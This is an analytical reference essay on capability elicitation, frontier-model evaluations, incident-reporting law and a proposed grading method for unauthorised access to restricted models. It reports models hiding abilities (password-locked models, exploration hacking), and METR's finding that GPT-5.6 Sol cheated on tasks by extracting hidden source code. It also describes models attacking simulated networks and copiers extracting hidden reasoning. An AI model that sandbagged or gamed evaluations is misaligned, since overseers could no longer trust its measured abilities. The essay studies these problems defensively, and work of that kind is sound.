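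Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance. They trained each one to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate a poor 1-billion-parameter model in this way.

A model can possess an ability without exhibiting it. It exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability itself, such as by including a French–English dictionary in a translation test. On this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because somebody may later find a better prompt.

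A locked model might solve 80% of problems with the password and 5% without it. An outsider who doesn't know the password and tries 300 problems will get an accurate estimate of the 5%. Trying 3,000 would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 80%.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. When they trained the model further on good example answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance on tasks that called for long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability without any example answers. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model got so few answers right that the training had little to reinforce.

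An outsider with black-box access usually can't use either method, because both change the model's weights, so they have to rely on prompting, which is much less dependable. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to make their models resist clever prompts, so their results don't show how often an ingenious outsider would find a hidden ability. The password is also artificial, but the paper cites an ordinary example of the same problem, in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

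More recent work considers models that might hold back deliberately. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model which recognises an attempt to draw out a dangerous ability may conceal that ability, even during reinforcement learning. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally that tests of behaviour show the least a model can do, but can't show the most unless the model cooperates, because a model that notices every distinction its examiner notices can imitate a less able model perfectly. Pushing the model harder doesn't solve this, though a more perceptive examiner might.

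Deliberate concealment of capabilities is probably a minor problem for an intruder with a few days of access, compared with poor prompts, missing tools and active safeguards. If a user's cybersecurity request set off Fable 5's classifiers, Opus 4.8 would have answered instead, so the user would not have been testing Fable 5.

### What AISI learned about Mythos Preview

Authorised testers have better tools than intruders and help from the developer, so their results give a rough upper limit on what anyone could learn in a short time. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model. The evaluation included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed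 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

These successes established that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. The failures were much less informative. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the test did not measure its skill with the industrial ones. Its results were also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

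A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed the first range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. If the earlier version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, its failures were compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and even if the two versions were equally good, there was about a one in ten chance that all three successes would go to the newer one. The newer version was probably better, but the earlier version's failure in April was a poor predictor of the results in May.

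Findings like these also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

### Three answers to one question

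METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. This is so much work that METR may take some time to measure a new model, or skip it.

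In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. OpenAI provided the finished model, a version with its guardrails removed, the full reasoning traces, and a guide to setting up the software around the model. METR still could not get a reliable figure, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

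| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research and could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. Someone with query access alone would have lacked the private scores and the hidden reasoning, and might not have noticed the cheating.

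The information that came with the access had helped METR before. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

In early 2026, METR spent a month assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR later wrote in a progress report (2026) that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. A month of plain queries would not have supported the same conclusion.

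Even deep access leaves some doubt. In the October assessment of Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI research abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

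### When testers and the developer disagree

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how a competent outside tester can miss something the developer finds. Irregular's largest test set, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones. If specialists can't reliably predict what a model will find difficult, a casual user is unlikely to choose revealing tests by instinct.

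Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite". There were only seven, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Even if they were a fair sample of problems at that level, seven failures would be compatible with a success rate of about 35%.

In separate tests, OpenAI's experts saw Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a file was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer. Irregular had not seen Astra succeed against fully hardened targets. The targets and methods differed, so both findings can be correct, but a government that had seen only Irregular's results might reasonably have rated the model as less dangerous than OpenAI did.

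### Could a casual user tell that a model had crossed a threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protection. Under OpenAI's policy, a model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

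Someone who uses the model to build websites learns almost nothing about either condition. A user who asks for an exploit and gets one learns more, but would still have to confirm that the flaw was unknown, that the target was properly hardened, and that their own hints had not helped, and then repeat this for "many" systems. OpenAI itself first said only that Astra might reach the threshold, and gathered more evidence before deciding that Astra had reached it.

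A casual user almost certainly couldn't tell how capable the model was. They might notice that it was better than the one they normally used, especially if they gave both the same tasks. General impressions are less reliable. In the early imitation experiments, paid raters often mistook a confident style for ability.

A skilled security researcher could learn much more. If a model produced a complete attack on an up-to-date browser in a few days, with little guidance, it would be hard to believe that it was far below the threshold. An attacker only needs to know whether the model can do their particular job, not whether it meets the threshold. Getting a working exploit from it would show that it can, and would also give them what they were after.

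Biological thresholds are harder still to judge from outside, because testing a laboratory protocol takes so much longer than testing an exploit.

### How much has the developer already published?

Developers have often published more about a model's capabilities than an intruder could discover. On 1 September 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The announcement quoted the threshold, gave benchmark results and described the kinds of system the model had broken into. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that all three models of the previous generation had High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and that none had reached that level in improving AI itself.

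Anthropic was similarly open about Mythos Preview. On the day the Discord group got in, its members could read that the model had found zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, which they would never have learned from using it to build websites. A rival could read the same documents, and that may often be enough to decide whether a model is worth copying. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of release, so it evidently didn't need long private testing to make that decision.

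If the developer has already described the model, brief access adds little to what outsiders know about its peak abilities. But they can learn practical details that companies have less reason to publish, such as which ordinary tasks the model does badly. These details could help a rival decide how to compete, though anyone can discover them once the model goes on sale.

Access to an unannounced model can also reveal that the model exists. Bloomberg's source said the Discord group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. A competitor might have learned more from a few hours with one of those than from two weeks with Mythos Preview, because it could have seen what Anthropic was working on and roughly how far the work had got. The competitor would still not know how Anthropic had built the model, and its advantage would end when Anthropic announced the model.

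Published results are also less reliable because developers choose what to test and report. Authorised outsiders provide only a partial check. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. An intruder could publish without permission, and the company would find it hard to dismiss a documented case of the model succeeding at a task. Repeated failures would be much weaker evidence, because the company could reasonably reply that the intruder hadn't known how to use the model.

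## How should a laboratory grade an access incident?

Existing rules on AI incidents mostly concern stolen weights, dangerous behaviour by the model, and physical harm. An outsider who queries a restricted model for a week and obtains a browser exploit may not trigger any of those rules. A laboratory therefore needs its own way to judge how serious such an incident is.

### What developers must report

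California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An archive copy, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
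- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A developer has 15 days from discovering such an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

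Query access alone meets none of these tests. The law defines model weights as numerical parameters, and someone who sends prompts does not normally receive them. In an unusual case, an outsider might recover a model's final layer through queries, as researchers did with two OpenAI models in 2024. That person would hold some of the weights, but the incident would count only if it caused death or injury.

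The catastrophic-risk test could cover harm from an exploit, but only in extreme cases. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If an intruder got an exploit from the model and launched the attack personally, the attack might fall outside the definition even if it caused more than $1 billion of damage, because a human directed it. An attack that a model carried out alone, like the ones in AISI's simulated network, would fit the definition better.

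The law also excludes information that anyone could get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. It does not exclude information that another company's model would have supplied, so a legal assessment and an estimate of uplift can differ for the same output. The law's baseline is close to the pre-AI baseline Anthropic uses in its biological tests.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four tests with a shorter deadline. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI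 Models* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader and less clear. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines for incidents to which the developer's model contributed, directly or indirectly:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
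- five days for "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks"
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights

The clock starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough.

A stolen login might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code's glossary, "including" introduces examples, not a complete list, so the breach need not involve weights. But the deadline applies when the model's involvement *led to* the breach, and with a stolen login the breach comes before any use of the model. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which overrides the code's wording, depends on results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham &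 Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

Harmless query access looks more like what the code calls a near miss, where a serious incident was possible but didn't happen. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own. But if it seriously weakens the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the developer must update its safety report on the model and share the new version with the EU's AI Office.

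The test that best fits query access comes from a private agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to warn each other about certain dangers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes one category as "threats involving unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier models". This wording doesn't mention weights, so it could cover an outsider who only queried a model. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and it is unclear how the companies use it in practice.

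| Rule | Test closest to an access incident | Deadline | Does query access count without theft or harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Access to weights that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Unclear, but probably a near miss at most |
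| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Unauthorised access to a frontier model | Unclear | Yes, if it threatens national security or public safety |

### What the companies' own frameworks cover

The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, but these mainly grade models and say little about how to grade incidents.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats ordinary use of a model as a possible route to catastrophe. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that its developer show that neither using the developer's products nor stealing the weights would make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. By that reasoning, an intruder with a working login could matter as much as someone who steals the weights. The policy has no section on grading incidents. Anthropic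 deals with its legal duties in a separate document, which covers the protection of weights and the response to safety incidents, according to Anthropic's *Compliance Framework SB53*.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a grading procedure. Staff use an internal response plan to decide whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is. They then check whether any law requires a report and whether other outside contact is advisable. The framework doesn't include the severity scale, so outsiders can't tell where a stolen login would fall on it.

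It does include three tiers of cyber ability. A tier 1 model offers help equivalent to that of public resources, or assists with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model gives small organisations substantial uplift, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Tier 3 closely matches OpenAI's Critical threshold. The tiers help investigators judge the most an intruder could have obtained, but not what they did obtain, since an intruder could use a tier 3 model for something harmless, such as building a website.

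An intrusion can also happen before the developer knows which tier applies. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced on 1 September that the model had met the threshold. Anyone who gained access between those dates would have been using a model whose danger OpenAI was still assessing.

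Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides protections into security measures, meant to "prevent the exfiltration or unauthorized modification of model weights", and deployment measures, which counter misuse by people outside the company. A stolen login fits neither category well, because the weights are not taken and the company did not choose to give the user access. The framework also allows Google to skip its main capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. That is reasonable while the testers are trustworthy, but it is no longer justified once an intruder has a tester's account.

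Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models already have few protections. A laboratory can grade an access incident in the same way, by comparing what the intruder gained with what those public models already offer. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders, which is a danger whenever a company grades its own incidents.

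### Security levels and ordinary severity scales

Anthropic's policy and the EU code both refer to work by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic suggests that developers of the most dangerous models would probably need roughly SL4.

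Security levels such as SL4 describe how well a laboratory protects its weights. They don't measure the consequences of an incident. A laboratory could protect its weights at SL4 while one of its partners lost control of a login. The EU code similarly asks developers to defend against an outside attacker roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and "no pre-existing access to the target organisation". The Discord group that reached Mythos Preview in April was probably much weaker than this, but it had a working account, which the code's attacker lacks.

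Ordinary severity scales for security incidents measure consequences, mostly for the organisation that suffered the breach. A typical 2012 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, ranks incidents by how much they disrupt the organisation's services, what happens to its information, and how difficult recovery is. An intruder's quiet use of a restricted model might rank near the bottom of such a scale, because the service kept running, no customer data leaked, and the laboratory could recover by cancelling one login. The ranking would be the same if the intruder had obtained an exploit for a popular browser, because the damage would fall on other people's computers.

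### Why the length of access is a poor measure

Duration is a poor measure of an incident's severity, although it is often the first thing investigators learn. A scale proportional to duration would rate two weeks of use by hobbyists as 336 times worse than one hour of use by an expert, even if the hobbyists built websites and the expert found a flaw in an operating system. Duration is also a poor guide to the number of answers collected, since fifty programs can collect about twenty times as many in a day as five people typing can in two weeks.

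The length of access still helps set an upper limit on how many answers outsiders collected. If ten accounts could each send 1,000 requests a day, they collected at most 140,000 answers in two weeks, even if no record of the prompts survives. An investigator can use that figure to rule out a collection of millions, but not to rule out that the outsiders obtained an exploit.

### A method based on what the outsider gained

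The grading method below is this reference's own proposal. No regulator or laboratory has adopted it, and its cut-offs are judgements informed by the evidence.

The investigator first lists each kind of lasting gain separately, because the same intruder may have taken both harmless website code and a dangerous exploit. The investigator then gives each gain two scores from 0 to 3, one for output and one for edge, which is the restricted model's advantage over the best public alternative for that task.

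| Score | Output: what the outsider took away | Edge: how a public alternative compares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of use once access ended | It would have done as well |
| 1 | Prompting methods, news of an unannounced model, or a small or unfocused set of answers | It would have needed more time or more skill from the user |
| 2 | At least 1,000 good examples of one specialised skill, or details of an unfixed software flaw | It does the task clearly worse, or its safeguards usually block the task |
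| 3 | A working exploit for an unfixed flaw, complete instructions for a dangerous weapon, or millions of varied answers | It can't do the task reliably |

The investigator then calculates:

grade = min(output, edge) + actor

The actor score is 1 if the output and edge scores are both above 0 and there is evidence that the person or group has the skill to use the output and has behaved in a way consistent with harmful use or copying. Otherwise it is 0, so a hostile expert who gained nothing does not raise the grade. Grades therefore run from 0 to 4, and the incident receives the highest grade of any single gain.

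Taking the smaller of the two scores works better than adding them. Two million varied answers from a model no better than its public rivals would score 3 for output and 0 for edge. Adding would give 3, although the outsider could have collected equally good answers from those rivals. However, the smaller score alone doesn't show the larger one, so the investigator should record both.

The kind of output matters as much as the number of answers. The cut-off of 1,000 examples comes from the *s1* experiment in mathematics, which used 1,000 carefully chosen problems, so a thousand random chats would score only 1. Harmless answers don't automatically get a low score, because a student model can learn harmful skills from them.

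The edge on blocked tasks falls to 0 or 1 if safeguards were active and the intruder had no jailbreak. With safeguards off, the edge can be 2 even when a public model has the same underlying ability, because the public version will refuse most dangerous requests. The comparison should use the alternatives available at the time of access, since an exploit can do damage before public models have the same ability. A second score using today's models would show how much of the danger remains.

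When logs are incomplete, the laboratory should give a range of scores. The low end should use only what the records establish, and the high end should use the worst outcome they leave reasonably possible. The actor score needs positive evidence at both ends, because otherwise every unidentified user would get the extra point. If the developer has not yet determined how capable the model is, as with Astra in August, the high end should assume that the model has the ability in question.

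### Three incidents graded

The examples below resemble real incidents, with some details assumed so that the scores can be exact.

| Incident | Output | Edge | Actor | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists, two weeks, full logs showing only websites | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same hobbyists, no logs | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| Two-day burst that obtained 1,600 reasoning traces on hard cybersecurity tasks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
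| Skilled user, one hour without safeguards, details of unfixed flaws | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The same user with a working exploit | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The hobbyists reach a model like Mythos Preview through a vetted partner's account. Full logs would show whether they asked only for simple websites, which public models could already build. Without logs, the laboratory has only the group's word for this. In April, Mythos Preview was far ahead of public models at writing exploits, so a grade of 3 remains possible, though it is unlikely if the group is telling the truth.

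If the group could also use unreleased, unannounced models, the low end of the grade would rise to 1, because the group could not have learned from public models that those models existed. The grade would still be far lower than two weeks of access might suggest.

The burst resembles the attempts to obtain hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI counted about 16,000 requests but did not count how many worked. The example assumes that one in ten did, giving 1,600 traces. A success rate of 6.25% would yield the 1,000 needed, if the traces were good and covered different problems. With fewer than 1,000 such traces, the output score would be 1 and the grade would fall to 2.

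The burst gets an edge score even though the model was on general sale, because the public could see only summaries of its traces. In OpenAI's experiment, full traces were clearly better than summaries for teaching difficult security tasks. For mathematics, where traces rebuilt from summaries can work almost as well, the edge score would be only 1. The burst gets the actor point for the coordinated use of thousands of accounts to get one kind of output, regardless of OpenAI's claim that some of the people involved had links to Moonshot.

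Grading only the two busiest days would also be a mistake, since OpenAI traced the activity back to 1 July. If one group was responsible, the laboratory should give the whole campaign a single grade, because small bursts graded separately could all fall below the cut-off.

The skilled user has only an hour, but arrives with prompts, software and a list of targets. With fifty programs, the user could run fifty one-hour searches at once, which might find a couple of flaws at the rate Anthropic's staff managed with OpenBSD. Details of unfixed flaws score 2 for output. The edge for finding flaws also scores 2, because public models in April were behind but could still find some.

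A working exploit would raise the grade to 4, because in April no public model could write exploits nearly as reliably. In December the same exploit would get 3. GPT-6 Astra is on general sale and has comparable ability, but its safeguards block most forbidden cyber requests, which leaves an edge of 2. An hour is too short for some attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of AISI's simulated network took more than five hours, so the user would have lost access partway through a similar job.

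None of the laws would necessarily require a report about the user with the exploit, because nobody has taken any weights or been hurt. The EU's five-day deadline could apply once somebody uses the exploit, but by then the best time to warn the software's maintainers would have passed.

### Can anyone know what the intruder intended?

A laboratory usually can't determine intent with confidence, so intent adds at most one point to the grade and never subtracts any. The hobbyists who said they meant no harm could still have sold an exploit later, or someone could have copied it from their computers. Investigators can learn little from a person's stated motives about who will eventually hold the output.

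Behaviour is better evidence than stated motives, though some of it is ambiguous. A thief might hide from the developer, but so might a hobbyist who wants to keep playing with a new model. Running thousands of fake accounts to collect the model's reasoning is harder to explain innocently. Looking for flaws in a browser could be research or preparation for an attack, and what the person does next can help show which.

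A researcher who reports the flaws to the maintainers and hands over the prompts should not get the actor point. The output score also falls when the maintainers fix the flaws. The laboratory can therefore grade an honest researcher more leniently without relying on a promise. The method will sometimes be unfair to honest people who say nothing, but it adds only one point on an internal scale, and a laboratory should not treat that point as proof of guilt.

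A stronger version of the objection is that skill is just as hard to observe. Someone who knows they are being watched may send clumsy prompts on purpose, or use a restricted model only for the one step they can't manage alone. That user's actor score would probably be too low. The output and edge scores would still reflect a working exploit, so the mistake would lower the grade from 4 to 3 rather than to 0.

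### Do high grades invite overreaction?

People can disagree about an incident's grade, as the government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests. On the evidence in Amazon's report, the grading method would give the bypass behind that order a 0, because public models could do the same work. Officials were worried about what the technique might have produced against harder targets, which is the high end of the range. A single number would have hidden that disagreement, whereas a range with reasons attached would have shown both sides which further test could settle it.

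Officials or journalists may still see "0 to 3" and report a 3. A laboratory that expects this will be tempted to choose the lower number or to avoid grading the incident at all. This temptation is a drawback of the method that careful labelling won't completely remove.

If only proven harm counted, a company could keep its grades low by keeping poor records. Grading with a range gives it a reason to keep good logs, because missing logs raise the high end. The EU code similarly argues for tracking information before a serious incident occurs, because the relevant details may otherwise be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns of the incident.

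Someone with no stake in the product should also be able to check the scores. The code already asks developers to record an incident's dates, chain of events, and inputs and outputs. With that record and a note of which public models the laboratory used for comparison, an outside expert could rescore the incident, much as Katie Moussouris assessed Amazon's report in June. If the expert's grade differs from the laboratory's, the separate scores will show whether they disagree about what the outsider took, how good the public alternatives were, or who the outsider was.

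## What should a laboratory do before and after an incident?

A laboratory that discovers an outsider using a restricted model has to stop the access quickly and then work out, more slowly, what the outsider took. Investigators can do this well only if the laboratory kept good records before the incident, and they will have less to find if the model's interface returned little information.

### Cut off access, then read the logs

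The laboratory should cancel the login the outsider used, end its open sessions and look for other accounts that behave the same way. Companies that copy models expect to lose accounts. A September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI says that Chinese developers' tactics include switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Cancelling a single login to a restricted model is much more likely to end the incident than blocking one of a copier's accounts. Anthropic has shut down some copying accounts less than two hours after they began their attacks (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). That would be fast enough to interrupt even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of AISI's test network.

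Investigators can sometimes learn more by letting an intruder continue while they watch. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says this gave it "unprecedented visibility" into how such campaigns develop. It doesn't say whether it left any accounts open on purpose. Another day of watching gives someone copying a public model a little more training data, but if a restricted model can write an exploit overnight, the harm from another day of access could far outweigh the value of the information.

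On the first day, the laboratory should also suspend routine deletion of its logs. A complete log records every prompt and reply, any files and tool calls, the account and network address, and which safeguards were on.

Suppose five people used a model for two weeks. Without logs, the laboratory would know only that they could have collected about 7,000 answers by hand, or 2 million with software, and that any of them might have been an exploit. If it had kept logs, investigators might find 7,000 exchanges, 6,940 about websites and 60 about a browser. Security staff could read those 60 and run any code in them on an isolated machine. If they found one real flaw and no working exploit, the laboratory would know whom to warn and could narrow a wide range of possible severity grades to one.

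If the laboratory has only the prompts, staff can send them to the model again. The new answers will differ from the originals because the model's output is partly random, but they give a fair idea of what the outsiders probably received.

After the July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, OpenAI stated publicly that the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored user conversations. This statement is useful because it rules out several worse incidents and lets customers judge whether to worry about their own data. But OpenAI counted the attempts and not the successes, so its account does not show how much the operators obtained.

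### What contractors and resellers hide

A provider's log shows which account made a request, but not necessarily who was using the account. The group that reached Mythos Preview in April reportedly used a contractor's permission in an outside vendor's environment, so its requests may have looked like the contractor's own work. Only the vendor's login records could have distinguished the two. Before an incident, a laboratory should therefore specify in its contracts how long vendors must keep those records and how quickly they must hand them over.

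Resellers make users even harder to identify. The agencies describe aggregators that automatically obscure information about users, proxies known as "transfer stations" that get around geographic restrictions, and premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share across teams of developers. The number of accounts can therefore be much larger or smaller than the number of people using them. If the provider still has every prompt and answer, it can list what users obtained without knowing who has it. The provider's log also wouldn't show whether someone had stolen a partner's stored transcripts.

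OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by controlling who may resell access to its models. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under rules that took effect on 20 November 2026, a company needs approval before it lets third parties connect directly to OpenAI's models, but not if it only builds a model into its own application.

### Warn the people at risk and repair the route

If the outsiders found a software flaw, its maintainers need to know as soon as someone has confirmed it. Laboratories already do this for flaws they find in their own tests. When OpenAI announced Astra's results in September, it said it was disclosing two vulnerabilities to the maintainers (Fortune, 2026). Disclosure should be faster after an incident than after an ordinary test, because someone outside the laboratory already knows about the flaw. Anthropic's experts normally check serious findings before reporting them, which spares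 volunteers many false alarms. After an intrusion, they should first check the findings that have working exploits, and send a clearly labelled early warning if checking would take more than a day or so.

The laboratory should notify the authorities next, within any deadlines that apply. It should also warn partners and other laboratories, since an intruder who loses an account at one company may try another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation attacks, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. The agencies want cloud platforms and aggregators to take part too, because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them.

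Competitors who exchange information risk violating antitrust law. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests basing guidance on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, which Congress had extended only to 30 September 2026. Companies can reduce the legal and security risks by limiting what they share. They can share network addresses and account patterns to help other laboratories recognise the intruder, but should give details of an unfixed flaw only to people who can fix it.

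Finally, the laboratory has to close the route of entry. If Bloomberg's source was right, the April group guessed Mythos Preview's online location from the format of earlier ones. The guess worked only because the servers accepted an account that should not have had access to that model, so a less predictable format would help only a little. A more thorough repair is to give each account a list of permitted models and check the list on every request. That would also have kept the group away from the other unreleased models it reportedly used. OpenAI recommends that developers record successful attacks and repeat them whenever they update their safeguards, which is an easy way to check whether a repair still works.

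### Anthropic's limits on harvested reasoning

A laboratory can also limit in advance how much an intruder can collect. The leading companies have focused on restricting access to the reasoning trace, because it is so useful for training other models.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific version, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

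One of the methods changes how the API handles Claude's reasoning. Anthropic sends the reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, and their software returns the blocks with the next message so that Claude can continue its work. Copiers had found ways to make Claude reveal their contents. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option.

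On several recent models, only the account that created a block of encrypted reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use that block. A copier who loses an account therefore can't take its encrypted reasoning to a new one. This makes cutting off access more effective, because part of what the copier collected becomes unreadable.

Anthropic first applied the check on edited conversations to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. This was sensible against copiers who open fake accounts, but it would have missed an intruder using a trusted partner's older account. With Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account, including those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

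Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to detect extraction attempts. Its earlier *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the same design for jailbreaks. A fast classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The fast classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. For example, if it flags 5% of a million honest requests and the accurate classifier wrongly blocks 1% of those, users see 500 mistaken blocks, or 0.05% of the total.

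Anthropic puts the real rate of false positives below 0.1%, but a long agentic job may involve hundreds of requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a job of 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one mistaken block. In practice, errors probably fall mostly on a few users whose work resembles copying, so their risk would be higher and other users' risk lower.

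Anthropic now sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so honest customers pay for some requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers.

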